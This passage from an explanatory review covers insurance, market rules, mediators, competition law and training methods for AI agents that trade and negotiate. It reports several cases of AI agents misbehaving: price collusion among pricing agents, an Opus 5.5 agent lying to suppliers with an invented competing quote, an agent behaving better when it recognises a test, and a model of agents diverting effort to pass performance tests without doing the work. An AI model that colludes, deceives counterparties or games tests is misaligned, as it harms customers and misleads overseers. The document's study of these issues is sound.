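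The researchers also used records of 1,000 real coding jobs, with losses again estimated by the rules. They simulated stopping an agent for review whenever the expected saving exceeded the cost. This reduced the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%, to about $3,100. The method required reviewing 18.8% of jobs, while a panel of AI reviewers had to intervene in 51.3% to provide the same protection.

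More accurate premiums could not reduce the worst losses in the study, because the agents had already acted and no firm could respond to its premium. The study supports using action records to decide which jobs to review, but it does not test whether higher premiums make firms more careful.

### A simulated market with and without insurance

In *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure*, Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2026) simulated 300 firms in 11 industries for 300 days. A small language model, Qwen3-8B, decided for each firm whether to adopt AI, which of four vendors to use and whether to buy insurance, but not how carefully to run the AI. To generate realistic accidents, the researchers had an AI agent carry out 68,058 office tasks, such as cleaning up files and drafting emails, and converted its failures into losses.

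They ran the market three times with insurance and three times without, using matching starting conditions.

| Average result after 300 days | With insurance | Without insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 84.38% | 74.97% |
| Bankrupt firms, of 300 | 1.33 | 4.33 |
| Total capital (index) | 103.86 | 101.85 |

Insurance raised adoption in all three pairs of runs, by 5.9, 13.4 and 8.9 percentage points. Claim payments arrived when firms were short of cash, which kept some of them in business. Insurers collected $7.8 million in premiums and paid $4.7 million in claims, so the pool did not depend on selling cover below cost. The bankruptcy result is less certain, since it amounts to three firms in 300 and comes from only three pairs.

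The simulation held moral hazard and adverse selection constant, so insured firms could not become careless. The results are evidence that insurance can help firms survive accidents and make them more willing to use AI, but not that it makes their agents safer. If insured firms took less care, wider adoption could come with more accidents per agent.

### Why insurers may not make agents safer

According to the Institute for Law & AI, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that liability insurers will price AI risk in a way that encourages firms to reduce it. Insurers have failed to do this in other industries. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, cites critics who found that insurers underpriced coverage to win customers and encouraged firms to tick boxes or hide information to avoid liability.

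Insurers find it harder to price accurately when they have little data, so they usually start with limited cover and expand it as they learn from claims what to charge. Trout and colleagues expect this to fail for AI agents, because the length of task they can complete doubles roughly every four months and old claims soon become poor predictors of new ones. They propose using test results to fill some of the gap. But a premium based on tests rewards firms for passing them, and if an agent behaves better when it recognises a test, as Claude Fable 5.2 did in one experiment, its firm would pay less than the agent's risk warrants.

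Correlated losses are a problem even for an insurer that prices accurately. Suppose 1,000 firms use the same model, and each year there is a 1% chance that a fault in it costs every firm $100,000. The expected loss is $1,000 per firm, so the insurer collects $1 million a year. If the fault occurs, it owes $100 million. Insurers usually make their losses more predictable by taking on more customers, but that does not help here, because covering 10,000 firms would raise the insurer's income to $10 million and the possible bill to $1 billion.

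Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments, according to Trout and colleagues, so a failure at one of them could cause losses at many firms at once. They recommend that insurers exclude losses caused by failures at these companies until the industry can manage them. This exclusion protects insurers, but it leaves firms without cover for faults they cannot fix and gives the model's developer, which could fix them, no incentive to do so.

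### When regulation by insurance could work

Trout argues that insurance reduces harm when insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh the carelessness that coverage encourages. Insurers can inspect a firm, require safety practices, refuse coverage or pay for safety research. Room for improvement is greatest where firms would otherwise take too little care, for example because they have too few assets to pay for the harm they cause, are racing competitors or are overconfident.

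By this argument, insurance should help most with catastrophes that harm people who never bought the product. Customers can leave a company whose product keeps failing them, so companies already have some incentive to prevent ordinary failures. Bystanders can't apply that pressure, and founders easily underestimate the risk of a disaster that has never happened. The policies sold in 2026 mostly cover ordinary failures such as wrong payments and poor performance. They may still improve safety among small firms with few assets, like the bookkeeper in the example.

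Some historical evidence suggests that insurers can help reduce the risks they cover. American insurers helped found Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to research and certify electrical equipment. Trout and colleagues also credit insurers' inspectors and engineers with part of the 50% fall in workplace injury rates between 1926 and 1945. But employers had also become liable for injuries and had to buy insurance, so it is hard to separate the insurers' effect from the law's.

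Trout proposes a law requiring the most advanced AI developers to carry insurance against catastrophes only. Developers could not meet the requirement with a "pure captive", an insurer that a company sets up to cover itself. Instead, one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its policyholders, would cover the few major developers. Trout does not expect such an arrangement to arise without government intervention. Trout works for AIUC, which benefits if more companies need AI insurance, although the proposal would also restrict who could provide it.

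Compulsory insurance would affect how many firms use agents as well as how they run them. In the bookkeeping example, it would raise the firm's lowest cost from $6,000 to $18,000. If the agent were worth only $12,000 to the firm, the firm would stop using it, and welfare would rise because the expected harm to clients exceeded the benefit. But if the agent were worth $25,000, running it with approval would add $7,000 to welfare. If the insurer lacked data and charged $20,000 whether or not the firm paid for approval, the firm would stop paying for approval and the agent would add only $5,000. If the insurer charged more than $25,000 either way, the firm would stop using the agent.

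## Changing the market's rules and what agents can see

A stock exchange or an online marketplace rarely chooses the agents that trade on it, and it usually cannot inspect how their owners trained or instructed them. But it controls which actions the market allows, the order in which it handles them, and what each side can see. It can therefore try to make harmful conduct unprofitable while leaving the agents self-interested.

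One reason to start with the rules is that competition between owners can drive out cooperative agents. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models in four games where cooperation helps everyone but each player gains by not cooperating. Told to maximise their own points, five of the models almost never cooperated. The older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games and earned the least. When the researchers simulated owners switching to better-performing models, the more cooperative agents disappeared and everyone's payoff fell.

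### Taking the profit out of speed

Inverso, Tuosto and Žunić (2026) argue in *Fundamental Market Design as a Layer of AI-Agent Alignment* that aligning individual agents in financial markets may not be enough if an exchange's core rules reward a race for speed or the manipulation of timing, because agents that learn will find the strategies those rules reward.

Markets usually use a continuous order book, which handles orders one at a time. Suppose a seller is offering shares at $10.00 when news makes them worth $10.10. The seller sends a cancellation, and a faster trader sends an order to buy. If the order arrives a microsecond before the cancellation, the trader gains 10 cents a share at the seller's expense. This gain is a transfer, but traders spend money on faster connections to capture it, and sellers ask for slightly more to cover the risk.

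A frequent batch auction collects the orders that arrive within a short interval, say a tenth of a second, and clears them together. The cancellation now counts if it arrives before the interval ends. If it arrives later, the traders who want the shares have to outbid each other, which pushes the price towards $10.10 and leaves most of the gain with the seller. Being a microsecond faster is therefore worth almost nothing, even to trading programs built only to maximize their own profit.

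A drawback of batching is that prices no longer adjust continuously. Inverso and colleagues want exchanges to write their rules in a formal language, so that designers can prove some properties in advance, such as that no compatible orders remain unmatched. Collusion and the sudden withdrawal of offers depend on how traders respond, so designers cannot prove from the rules alone whether they will occur. The paper reports no experiments, so its claims about AI agents are predictions.

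### What each side should know

Extra information cannot hurt someone deciding alone, because they can ignore it. It can hurt traders in a market, because the other side may also learn something and demand more. Suppose a buyer values an item at $100 and it costs the seller $40. If each knows only their own number, the buyer might bid $80 and the seller ask $60, and they trade at the midpoint of $70. If each knows both numbers, the buyer might bid $50, since the seller would still profit, and the seller might ask $90, since the buyer would still gain. The bid is below the ask, so the sale fails and the $60 surplus is lost.

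*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in double auctions, where buyers and sellers both name prices. Three buyers and three sellers, all copies of one model, each submitted a single price. The auction paired the highest bid with the lowest ask, then the next highest with the next lowest, and completed a trade wherever the bid was at least as high as the ask. In one condition, agents knew how buyers ranked by value and how sellers ranked by cost, and in another they knew the exact values and costs. The table shows the share of the available gains that five of the ten models achieved.

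| Model | Rankings only | Exact values and costs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |

The auction still paired the right buyers and sellers. With Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, these pairs could have produced more than 99% of the gains, but many bids were below the asks. Full disclosure led sellers to ask for more in all ten models. It did the most harm in markets with wide margins, where there was the most to share. In those markets, nine models completed fewer trades and Sonnet 5 completed the same number. Pairings of different models also did worse, by 4.9 to 14.6 percentage points. Agents could not revise their prices, and a market that allowed a second round would probably lose less.

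Exact information was more useful when good deals were hard to find. In a barter game with two kinds of goods, exact information lowered GPT-6 Sol's share of the possible gains from 97.7% to 90.8% but raised Sonnet 5's from 72.1% to 85.6%. With ten kinds of goods, it helped nine of the ten models, and GPT-5.1's share rose from 63.8% to 80.4%.

In the third game, bargaining over a single item, whether the changes helped depends heavily on the measure. With full disclosure and six messages, Grok 4.7's agreement rate rose from 80% to 100%, but its score fell from 0.71 to 0.17. The score is a Nash product, which is higher when the gain is split evenly, so it fell because the agent that made the first offer took most of the gain. Total surplus rose because every deal in this game was worth making.

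Using a mediator kept the benefit of exact values without the greedier demands. The mediator received those values and proposed the exchange with the largest total gain, which either agent could refuse. The results were close to the best possible. In the same markets, agents negotiating directly did better with only rankings than with exact values. But this mediator knew the true values, whereas real owners could misreport theirs.

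Bichler and colleagues suggest that platforms could give sellers' agents delayed or aggregated market data instead of each rival's price history. That lowered prices when both agents had the same configuration, but it is less reliable when their configurations differ. In one pair of runs, a point-price agent with a full price history faced another that saw only summaries. Hiding the rival's price from the second agent cut its share of the profit from 86% to 25%, while the market price fell only from 0.28 to 0.25, about twice the competitive level. Rivals can also usually look up a shop's prices, because the shop has to show them to customers.

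### Published rules with fines

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested penalties in a market where two firms choose how much of two goods to produce. The price of each good is $100 minus half its total output. One firm makes the first good for $40 a unit and the second for $50, and the other firm's costs are reversed.

At the Nash equilibrium both firms make both goods, the price is $63.33 and each firm earns $1,444 a round. If they divide the market and each makes 60 units of its cheaper good, the price is $70 and each earns $1,800. As with the insurer's penalties for naming the wrong model, a fine deters them only if it is at least the gain divided by the chance of detection. The gain is $356 a round, so if the chance of detection is 50%, the fine must be at least $711. A fine of 35% of the round's profit, or $630, is too small, but 75%, or $1,350, is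 enough.

In the experiment, a public document listed the penalties before the first round. After each round, a simple program checked the firms' output for warning signs, such as one firm dominating a good. A first violation brought a warning, and later ones brought fines of 35%, 75% and then 100% of the round's profit, with temporary suspension as a last resort. Firms that returned to normal output could earn credits against their fines. Each agent's prompt included its current status and how to recover.

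Across 90 runs per condition, with models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, the share of runs with "severe" collusion was 50.0% without rules, 44.4% with a written ban that carried no penalties, and 5.6% with enforced rules. Pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents scored worse with the written ban than without it. Under the enforced rules, the program issued 427 fines.

These results are weaker evidence about welfare than about whether firms obey the rules. The severity score measures how far firms specialise and how concentrated each good's production is, which is much the same behaviour the program fined. But specialisation can be good for customers. In the experiment that this one replicates, agents often made about 80 units of one good and 5 of the other. The last row of the table shows the total surplus across both goods if firms did the same here.

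| Output of each firm | Price ($) | Profit per firm ($) | Consumer surplus ($) | Total surplus ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium (47 and 27) | 63.33 | 1,444 | 2,689 | 5,578 |
| Divided market (60 and 0) | 70.00 | 1,800 | 1,800 | 5,400 |
| Divided market (80 and 5) | 57.50 | 1,438 | 3,613 | 6,488 |

Both divided markets count as severe collusion, but in the last row customers pay less than at the Nash equilibrium, and welfare is higher because the lower-cost producer makes almost everything. The reported profits suggest that many of the runs without rules were closer to the last row than to the middle one. The two firms earned an average of $79,829 per run, which they would have earned in about 28 rounds at the Nash equilibrium. The runs probably lasted longer than that, since agents saw up to 30 rounds of history. If so, the supposedly colluding firms earned less than competing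 firms would have. The fines clearly changed what the agents did, but customers may not have gained.

### Lowering prices among language-model sellers

In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) measured prices directly. Two DeepSeek-V3.1 agents sold similar products for 300 rounds under a prompt that warned them not to undermine profitability. The competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price was 1.93. Garra ran each condition seven times.

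| Intervention | Average price | Runs above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning that the market is monitored | 1.58 | 6 of 7 |
| Expected damages | 1.51 | 3 of 7 |
| Third seller with random prices | 1.33 | 0 of 7 |

The damages work through the profit that each agent sees:

profit shown = actual profit − chance of detection × accumulated overcharge

The chance of detection rises with the market price, and the overcharge accumulates while a firm's price stays above the competitive level. The agents did not know the formula, and their notes contained no clear sign that they suspected a regulator. Garra took the idea from an economic model of cartels in which a fixed fine has no effect on the price a cartel eventually settles at. A fixed fine is the same whether the overcharge is one cent or fifty, so a cartel that has accepted the risk has no reason to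 moderate its price, whereas damages that grow with the overcharge give it one.

The third seller chose prices at random around 1.47. Its presence lowered the competitive price to 1.38, so part of the drop is the ordinary effect of more competition. A regulator also cannot easily create a real competitor.

Changing the prompt was at least as effective as the damages. A version that reminded agents that lower prices usually increase sales produced an average price of 1.40 with no other intervention. Owners have little reason to choose that wording, though. The ranking of the remedies is also tentative because it is based on seven runs of one model.

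The effects of written bans are even harder to predict. When Keppo and colleagues told two patient GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, without explaining how, the price fell to 1.04, barely above the cost of 1.00 and 29% below the competitive price. Customers would benefit, but a seller that also had to pay rent would soon go out of business. In the market with two goods, a written ban made agents using the same model divide the goods between them more sharply.

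### A mediator that agents may use

A mediator can remove the incentive to cheat without fines or payments between the agents. In the earlier two-agent example, each agent gets 1.5 if both take the detour and 1.0 if both go fast, but an agent that goes fast alone gets 1.9. Suppose a mediator offers to act for any agent that asks, and its rule is public. If both agents delegate, the mediator takes the detour for both. If only one delegates, the mediator goes fast for that agent.

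If an agent's rival delegates, the agent now gets 1.5 by delegating and 1.0 by going fast itself. If the rival goes fast on its own, the agent gets 1.0 either way. Delegating is therefore never worse than going fast, so both agents can use the mediator without trusting each other, though they have to trust the mediator to follow its rule.

Tewolde and colleagues let the models design the mediators. Each agent proposed a rule, the agents voted, and each then decided whether to delegate to the winning mediator. The table compares this with other arrangements, on a scale from 0% if nobody cooperates to 100% if everybody does. The last column shows the result after simulated owners switched to the models that earned the most.

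| Arrangement | Average | After switching |
|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 7% | 2% |
| Changing partners, with records of past conduct | 23–32% | – |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts with payments between players | 80% | 100% |

Contracts did better at first mainly because GPT-4o and a small Qwen model often failed to delegate even when it was in their interest. In theory, all these arrangements can support full cooperation, provided that repeated play has enough future rounds and that agents who change partners have full records. But it also remains an equilibrium for everyone to refuse to cooperate, so a platform that offers a mediator still has to get agents to use it.

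Mediation can also start earlier, when owners decide which agents to deploy. *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* (Madmon and Tennenholtz) gives an example in which two owners each choose a strong or a cheap model, and one of them can add a tool that looks up market prices. When both owners act in their own interest, their payoffs total 7.80. Banning the tool raises the total to 8.47 but lowers the payoff of the owner who loses it from 3.90 to 3.85.

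The paper then uses data from bargaining between 13 real models. Restricting both owners to Google's Gemini models, excluding the outdated Gemini 1.5 Flash, raised welfare by 11%. If that model was allowed, the owners could end up worse off than with no restriction. A more flexible scheme recommended a pair of models and gave vouchers if both owners complied. It raised welfare by about 30%, and the vouchers cost about 10% of the original welfare. Madmon and Tennenholtz acknowledge that intervention can stifle innovation and that some markets correct themselves, so a platform would need evidence of a problem before intervening.

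Mediators work just as well for cartels. The two shops from the pricing example could delegate to a mediator that charges $2 if both join and $1.02 if only one does. Tewolde and colleagues warn of this risk, which is one reason competition law matters for mediators.

### What competition law says

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. The Supreme Court has long held that firms do not break it merely by watching each other and charging similar high prices. Section 1 therefore does not cover two pricing agents that each learn to keep prices high without any agreement between their owners.

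Shared software is riskier. In 2024 the Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software used landlords' private data to recommend rents. A settlement proposed in November 2025 would restrict RealPage's use of such data. But in August 2025 a federal appeals court ruled for a group of Las Vegas hotels, finding that licensing the same pricing software did not in itself unlawfully restrain trade.

California went further with AB 325, passed in 2025 and in force since January 2026. It covers any "common pricing algorithm", meaning a method that two or more parties use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. The law bans using or distributing one as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and it bans coercing someone into adopting the price the algorithm recommends. It also makes cases under the state's competition act easier to bring, because plaintiffs no longer have to allege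 facts that tend to rule out independent action. Two shops that run the same language model on each other's prices might be using a common pricing algorithm, but without an agreement or coercion, the law does not prohibit the high prices they reach.

European Union law similarly prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" between firms, under Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty, but lets each firm adapt independently to what its rivals do. This rule can be easy to break. In the *Eturas* case of 2016, travel agencies were sent a message through a booking system saying that it was capping their discounts. The EU's highest court held that agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have taken part in a concerted practice unless they distanced themselves from it. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, a firm is responsible for its pricing algorithm much as it is for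 an employee. Article 102, on abuse of a dominant position, can in principle apply to several firms that are dominant together, but this would be difficult to prove for independent algorithms.

The law is thus best suited to conduct that leaves evidence of contact, such as the emails in which Vending-Bench agents proposed minimum prices. It largely misses the silent coordination in most of the pricing experiments. Banning such coordination would be hard, since a seller has to take rivals' prices into account to compete. Damages like those in Garra's experiment avoid the question of whether sellers agreed, but a court or regulator would have to calculate the competitive price.

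### The poisoned apple

Regulators who choose rules by predicting how agents will respond can become targets of manipulation. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *The Poisoned Apple Effect*, describe two people, Alice and Bob, who each pick an AI agent to bargain for them. A regulator first chooses among several markets, which differ in features such as whether the agents can exchange messages. The regulator wants the fairest result, meaning the most equal payoffs.

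At first, four agents are available, A to D. Then Alice releases a fifth, E.

| Agents available | Fairness in Market 4 | Fairness in Market 8 | Regulator's choice | Alice gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to D | 1.000 | No higher | Market 4 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| A to E | 0.976 | 0.990 | Market 8 | 0.52 | 0.46 |

If the regulator kept Market 4, Alice would use agent E and the result would be less fair. The regulator therefore moves to Market 8. Alice gains 0.03 and Bob loses 0.04 because E is available, even though neither side uses it in Market 8.

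Shapira and colleagues calculated more than 50,000 such cases from data on 13 language models. In about a third of the cases where a new agent helped one side and hurt the other, neither side used it. The calculations assume that owners and the regulator correctly predict every market's outcome. They do not show that any company has released a model for this purpose.

The researchers conclude that rules must adapt to new technology. When the regulator kept the old market after a release, its measure of fairness or efficiency got worse in about 40% of cases. But Alice's trick works only because the regulator adapts. Waiting until someone used E would only delay the move to Market 8. Banning E would restore the original result. Neither side uses E in Market 8, so neither would lose a tool it was using. Such a ban is feasible on a platform that supplies the agents, but much less feasible once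 anyone can download the model.

### Rules that lag behind agents

Rule-makers have to describe harmful conduct in advance, and agents that learn can search for whatever the description omits. In the experiment with fines, a firm could get relief only when market concentration, measured as the sum of the squared market shares, was at most 0.65. Two firms that split the market for a good 77 to 23 have a concentration of 0.646, which is within the limit. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents may learn to game fixed thresholds like this one.

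The objection is strongest against rules that depend on recognising bad conduct. A batch auction does not need to recognise it, because the auction removes the reward for being a microsecond faster whatever strategy an agent learns. The objection partly applies to damages, which need no list of forbidden tactics but depend on an estimate of the competitive price. If the regulator estimated that price at 1.60 in Garra's market, sellers charging 1.58 would owe nothing.

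Changing the rules late may also allow harm to continue after the change. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) studied language models that had already begun to collude, in a setting outside markets, and found that collusion could persist after the incentive for it was gone and after a partner had been replaced. A rule that would have prevented high prices may therefore fail to lower them if it is introduced after agents have begun to collude.

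Better records would shorten the delay. Bichler and colleagues recommend logging each pricing agent's prices, model version, prompt, memory, input data and any human overrides. An investigator could then tell whether prices rose after a new model, prompt or rule. Platforms are best placed to collect such logs and can change their own rules quickly, but the rules that earn them the most fees may not be the best for buyers and sellers together.

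## Training agents to weigh other people's interests

Payments, insurance contracts and market rules change what an agent earns but leave its aim alone. A developer or owner can instead change the aim, so that the agent counts the effects of its choices on other people. Suppose the agent that chooses between the fast, slow and detour actions now scores each one as

score = worth to the owner + w × worth to others

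If the agent gives other people's interests no weight (w = 0), it goes fast, which scores 1.0. The detour scores 0.6 + 0.9w, so the agent takes it without any payment once w is above about 0.44. The agent can therefore make the best choice for welfare even if it cares less than half as much about other people as about its owner.

An agent's owner can prompt it to weigh other people's interests, or a developer can train it to do so. Prompting is cheaper, but its effects are erratic, as the experiments with written bans on collusion showed.

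### A reward that multiplies two gains

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *GTALIGN*, trained a small language model to consider both the user and itself when it answers a question. They start from a simple game in which each gets a payoff of 1 if the user asks a vague question and the model answers at once, and 3 if the user asks a detailed question and the model gives a full answer with a follow-up question. But the model gets 0 if it asks what a vague question means, and the user gets 0 for writing a detailed question if the model answers at once. Either would lose by changing alone, so both tend to stay at 1.

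Before each reply, the trained model writes a payoff table with six cells. Each cell pairs a clear or vague question with one of three replies (an answer, a clarifying question, or an answer plus a follow-up question) and lists one payoff for the user and one for the model. The model then chooses a reply from the table and writes it.

During training, the reward for a reply is

reward = √(U × L)

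where U is the user's benefit and L the model's, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Half of U is the quality of the answer, and the rest rewards suitable length and short reasoning. L also includes quality and length, but 40% of it rewards the model for using the required format and building a sound table.

Like the Nash product, this reward favours helping whichever side is worse off: benefits of 0.9 and 0.1 earn 0.3, while 0.5 and 0.5 earn 0.5. A sum would treat the two cases alike. Zhu and colleagues place both rules in one family:

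W = (½U^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

W is the average of U and L when ρ = 1, approaches √(U × L) as ρ approaches 0, and depends almost entirely on the worse-off side when ρ is very negative. The requirement that W be zero if either side gets nothing rules out the average, but it does not single out the product, because every negative ρ also meets it.

The experiment compared four rewards on maths problems, writing tasks, ambiguous questions and harmful requests. The table averages the results over the four.

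| Reward used in training | User's benefit | Model's benefit | √(U × L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's benefit only | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Model's benefit only | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| Sum of both | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| Product of both | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

Training on the product of the model's and the user's benefits left the model's benefit the same as training on their sum did, but raised the user's, as the argument for the product predicts. Its combined score beat the best alternative on every task, by 7.2% on average. But users did better on three of the four tasks when training counted only their benefit. That version scored low on the model's benefit partly because of how L, the measure of that benefit, is defined. Using a particular format earns 40% of L, and that version seldom used it.

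Three human raters gave answers from the model trained on the product 4.15 out of 5, compared with 3.73 for a version trained to imitate good answers. They did not rate the versions trained on the sum or on the user's benefit alone.

The training prompt also conflicts with the reward, because the prompt instructs the model to choose the reply with the largest sum of the two sides' values, while the reward is based on their product. If one reply is worth 5 and 1 to the two sides and another is worth 2.5 to each, the first has the larger sum (6 against 5) but the second has the larger product (6.25 against 5).

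An operator can edit the payoff table while the model is running. When Zhu and colleagues added a penalty for long conversations to the user's side of the table, the model stopped asking a clarifying question and answered directly. They acknowledge that a company could edit the table to favour itself, though the table would give an auditor a record to check.

### Training on economic preferences

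The second party in GTAlign is not a counterparty in a deal. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) trained agents for two-player games and then tested them as competing sellers.

They first tried instruction. Whether the prompt described GPT-4o as purely self-interested or as balancing self-interest with morality, the model cooperated most of the time and responded little to changes in the payoffs. They then trained two versions of it, each on 400 worked examples of a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first. The answers came from this formula:

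value = (1 − κ) × expected payoff + κ × payoff if the other player did the same

The "rational" agent has κ = 0. The "moral" agent has κ = 0.5, so half of its score depends on what would happen if everyone acted as it does, an idea from Immanuel Kant.

In the earlier example with two agents, suppose the moral agent expects the other to go fast. It would get 0.6 by taking the detour, or 1.5 if the other agent took it too. It weights these payoffs equally, so it values the detour at 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.05 and going fast at 1.0. If it expects the other to take the detour, it values the detour at 1.5 and going fast at 1.45. It therefore takes the detour in both cases.

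Training changed behaviour in the intended direction. When the other player had cooperated, the moral agent also cooperated 89% of the time, and the rational agent never did. The difference carried over to questions about self-driving cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more pedestrians. The rational agent's willingness to buy one was 88 out of 100 if the passengers included a co-worker but 20 if they included a family member, while the moral agent's was about 66 in both cases.

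Training on a different game led both agents to make choices in a bargaining game that left both players worse off. One player could accept 15 points and leave the other with 85, or refuse and leave both with 10. Accepting scores higher under both formulas. GPT-4o without this training accepted 54% of the time, while the moral agent accepted 2% of the time and the rational agent never did.

The pricing test used the differentiated market in which the competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.93. One prompt emphasised long-run profit, and the other encouraged exploration and mentioned that undercutting raises sales. The table shows average prices over the last 20 of 300 rounds.

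| Sellers | Long-run profit prompt | Competition prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Two untrained GPT-4o agents | 1.84 | 1.53 |
| Two rational agents | 1.73 | 1.48 |
| Two moral agents | 1.64 | 1.44 |
| Moral agent facing a rational one | 1.68 | 1.49 |
| Rational agent facing a moral one | 1.66 | 1.48 |

If all sales took place at the average prices, replacing two untrained agents with two moral ones under the profit prompt would raise consumer surplus from about 39 to 56 per round and cut the sellers' combined profit from 66 to 57. Total surplus would rise by about 7%. Changing the prompt lowered the moral agents' price as much as training did. Each pairing had only three runs, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

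The Kantian rule's formula predicts high prices, although Lu and colleagues consider the moral agents' low prices consistent with the rule. The formula gives weight to what an agent would earn if every seller charged the same price as it does, and sellers would be better off if all of them charged more. In the example of the two shops that split $100 a day if both charge $2, suppose the rival charges $1.02. An agent with κ = 0.5 then values a price of $2 at 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 50 = 25, and a price of $1.02 at only 1. In Lu and colleagues' market, two agents that followed the formula exactly would charge about 1.71 in a one-round game. The training probably taught something other than the formula, and nobody knows whether that would carry over to another market.

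The formula leaves customers out because they are not players in the game. Training a seller's agent to weigh other people's interests can therefore backfire if those people are its rivals. An agent that cared equally about both shops' profits would charge $2.

### What developers ask of their models

Developers also publish descriptions of how their models should behave. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic says it wants its model to help both society and the people it works for, without acting unsafely, unethically or deceptively. It calls the parties the model serves "principals". These are Anthropic itself, the businesses that build on its models and the end users. The other party in a negotiation is not a principal, and the constitution asks Claude to be honest and considerate towards that party but not to represent its interests. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec rank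 whose instructions a model should follow and list preventing serious harm to users or others among their goals.

Both companies therefore describe an agent that works for its owner within limits, rather than one that maximises everyone's welfare. But stating an aim does not guarantee that an agent will follow it. Opus 5.5 rejected the cartels that Opus 5 had joined, yet it still lied to suppliers.

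### The case for loyalty

An owner could object to any agent that weighs strangers' interests. People hire an agent to get them the best deal, and an estate agent who sold a client's house cheaply because the buyer seemed nice would deserve to be sacked. Owners can decide for themselves whether to be generous with their own money, and they haven't asked the AI to decide for them.

In the bike sale, where any price between $30 and $80 suited both sides, an agent that maximised the product of the two gains would aim for $55. Its owner could lose $10 compared with the price the Opus agent obtained, and total surplus would be no higher. The buyer could also take advantage of the agent by claiming to be unable to pay more than $60. If the agent believed this, it would aim for $45.

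An agent that maximised the sum would be even worse for its owner. The sum is the same at any price in that range, so this agent would have no reason to bargain and might sell for $31 against a selfish buyer's agent.

Competition adds to the objection, because a firm whose agent gives money away earns less than its rivals and has reason to replace the agent, as the simulated owners did in Tewolde and colleagues' experiment. In a milder example, Lu and colleagues' mixed market, the rational agent earned about 7% more than the moral one at the average prices under the profit prompt. But the moral agent lost sales because it charged more and rarely adjusted its price, so its lower earnings did not come from generosity to customers.

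### What competition weeds out

Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, examines how far markets restrain agents with aims of their own. Each firm in the model gives an AI agent some computing capacity. The agent can use it for productive work or divert it to something the owner does not value, such as passing performance tests without doing the job. It maximises

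m × profit from useful work + score from diverted capacity

where m is the share of profit that firms expect to keep after economy-wide losses.

Prices discourage diversion even though the owner cannot control how the agent uses the capacity. When agents divert more, workers have less useful AI to work with, so firms want fewer workers and wages fall. Cheaper labour makes each remaining unit of useful AI more profitable. Since the agent also values profit, it diverts less than it would if wages had stayed the same. An agent that values the score only slightly may divert nothing.

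This restraint weakens if diversion can also harm everyone, such as through a failure that spreads between firms. In one illustration, such a loss destroys 99% of output and becomes more likely as agents divert more. If agents expect 3% of all capacity to be diverted, they value a dollar of profit at roughly 86 cents. If they expect 87%, they value it at about 2 cents, but the score keeps its full value. Either expectation can be self-fulfilling, so the same economy can settle at either level of diversion.

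Each investor ignores its small contribution to the common risk. In the investment example, owners install 1 unit of AI capacity when 0.86 would be best for people overall. With two industries, owners can instead install too little, because more AI in one industry can make useful work in the other more valuable.

Competition in this model works against whatever reduces the owner's profit. By the same logic, it would discourage generosity more than fraud. It would restrain an agent that gave discounts to strangers, though not necessarily stop it. It would not restrain an agent in this way for harming other firms, still less for lies that raised its owner's profit.

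The model does not test the claim that firms would replace a generous agent, because its firms cannot switch AI providers. Pinter leaves that choice for future work. The model also does not show how much disloyalty a real market would tolerate. With parameters estimated by four language models, agents divert between 1.0% and 6.6% of capacity, but those figures mostly reflect the language models' guesses about how much agents would divert without any common risk.

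### Loyalty within limits

The loyalty objection is much weaker against an agent that pursues its owner's goal but refuses to lie or break the law. The table compares four kinds of agent in three situations. In the middle situation, the agent is selling a faulty appliance for its owner. Lying earns the owner $20 and costs the buyer $10, while telling the truth would lose the sale.

| What the agent maximises | Bike sale | Faulty appliance | Route |
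|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's gain | Highest price it can get | Lies | Fast |
| Owner's gain, within limits | Highest price it can get honestly | Tells the truth | Fast, if legal |
| Sum of gains | Any price from $30 to $80 | Lies | Detour |
| Product of gains | $55 | Tells the truth | Detour |

The agent that maximises total surplus lies about the appliance because the lie adds $10 to the total. Maximising welfare therefore does not guarantee honesty. The agent with limits tells the truth without estimating what the appliance is worth to anyone, so it also avoids most of the disputes over what welfare is.

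Defenders of such limits reply that an honest agent deprives its owner of nothing the owner had a right to. A lawyer owes a client loyalty but may not lie to the court for them, and few people would call that a betrayal. Honesty does have a limited cost to the owner. The Opus 5.5 agent that invented a competing quote saved up to 35 cents a can, which an honest agent might have had to pay. Bluffing is a harder case because many human negotiators think it fair to say $60 is their lowest price when they would take $30.

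This reply is convincing for fraud, but it leaves a lot of lost welfare unaddressed. The seller in the earlier price example could still raise its price from 20 to 60 without lying or breaking the law.

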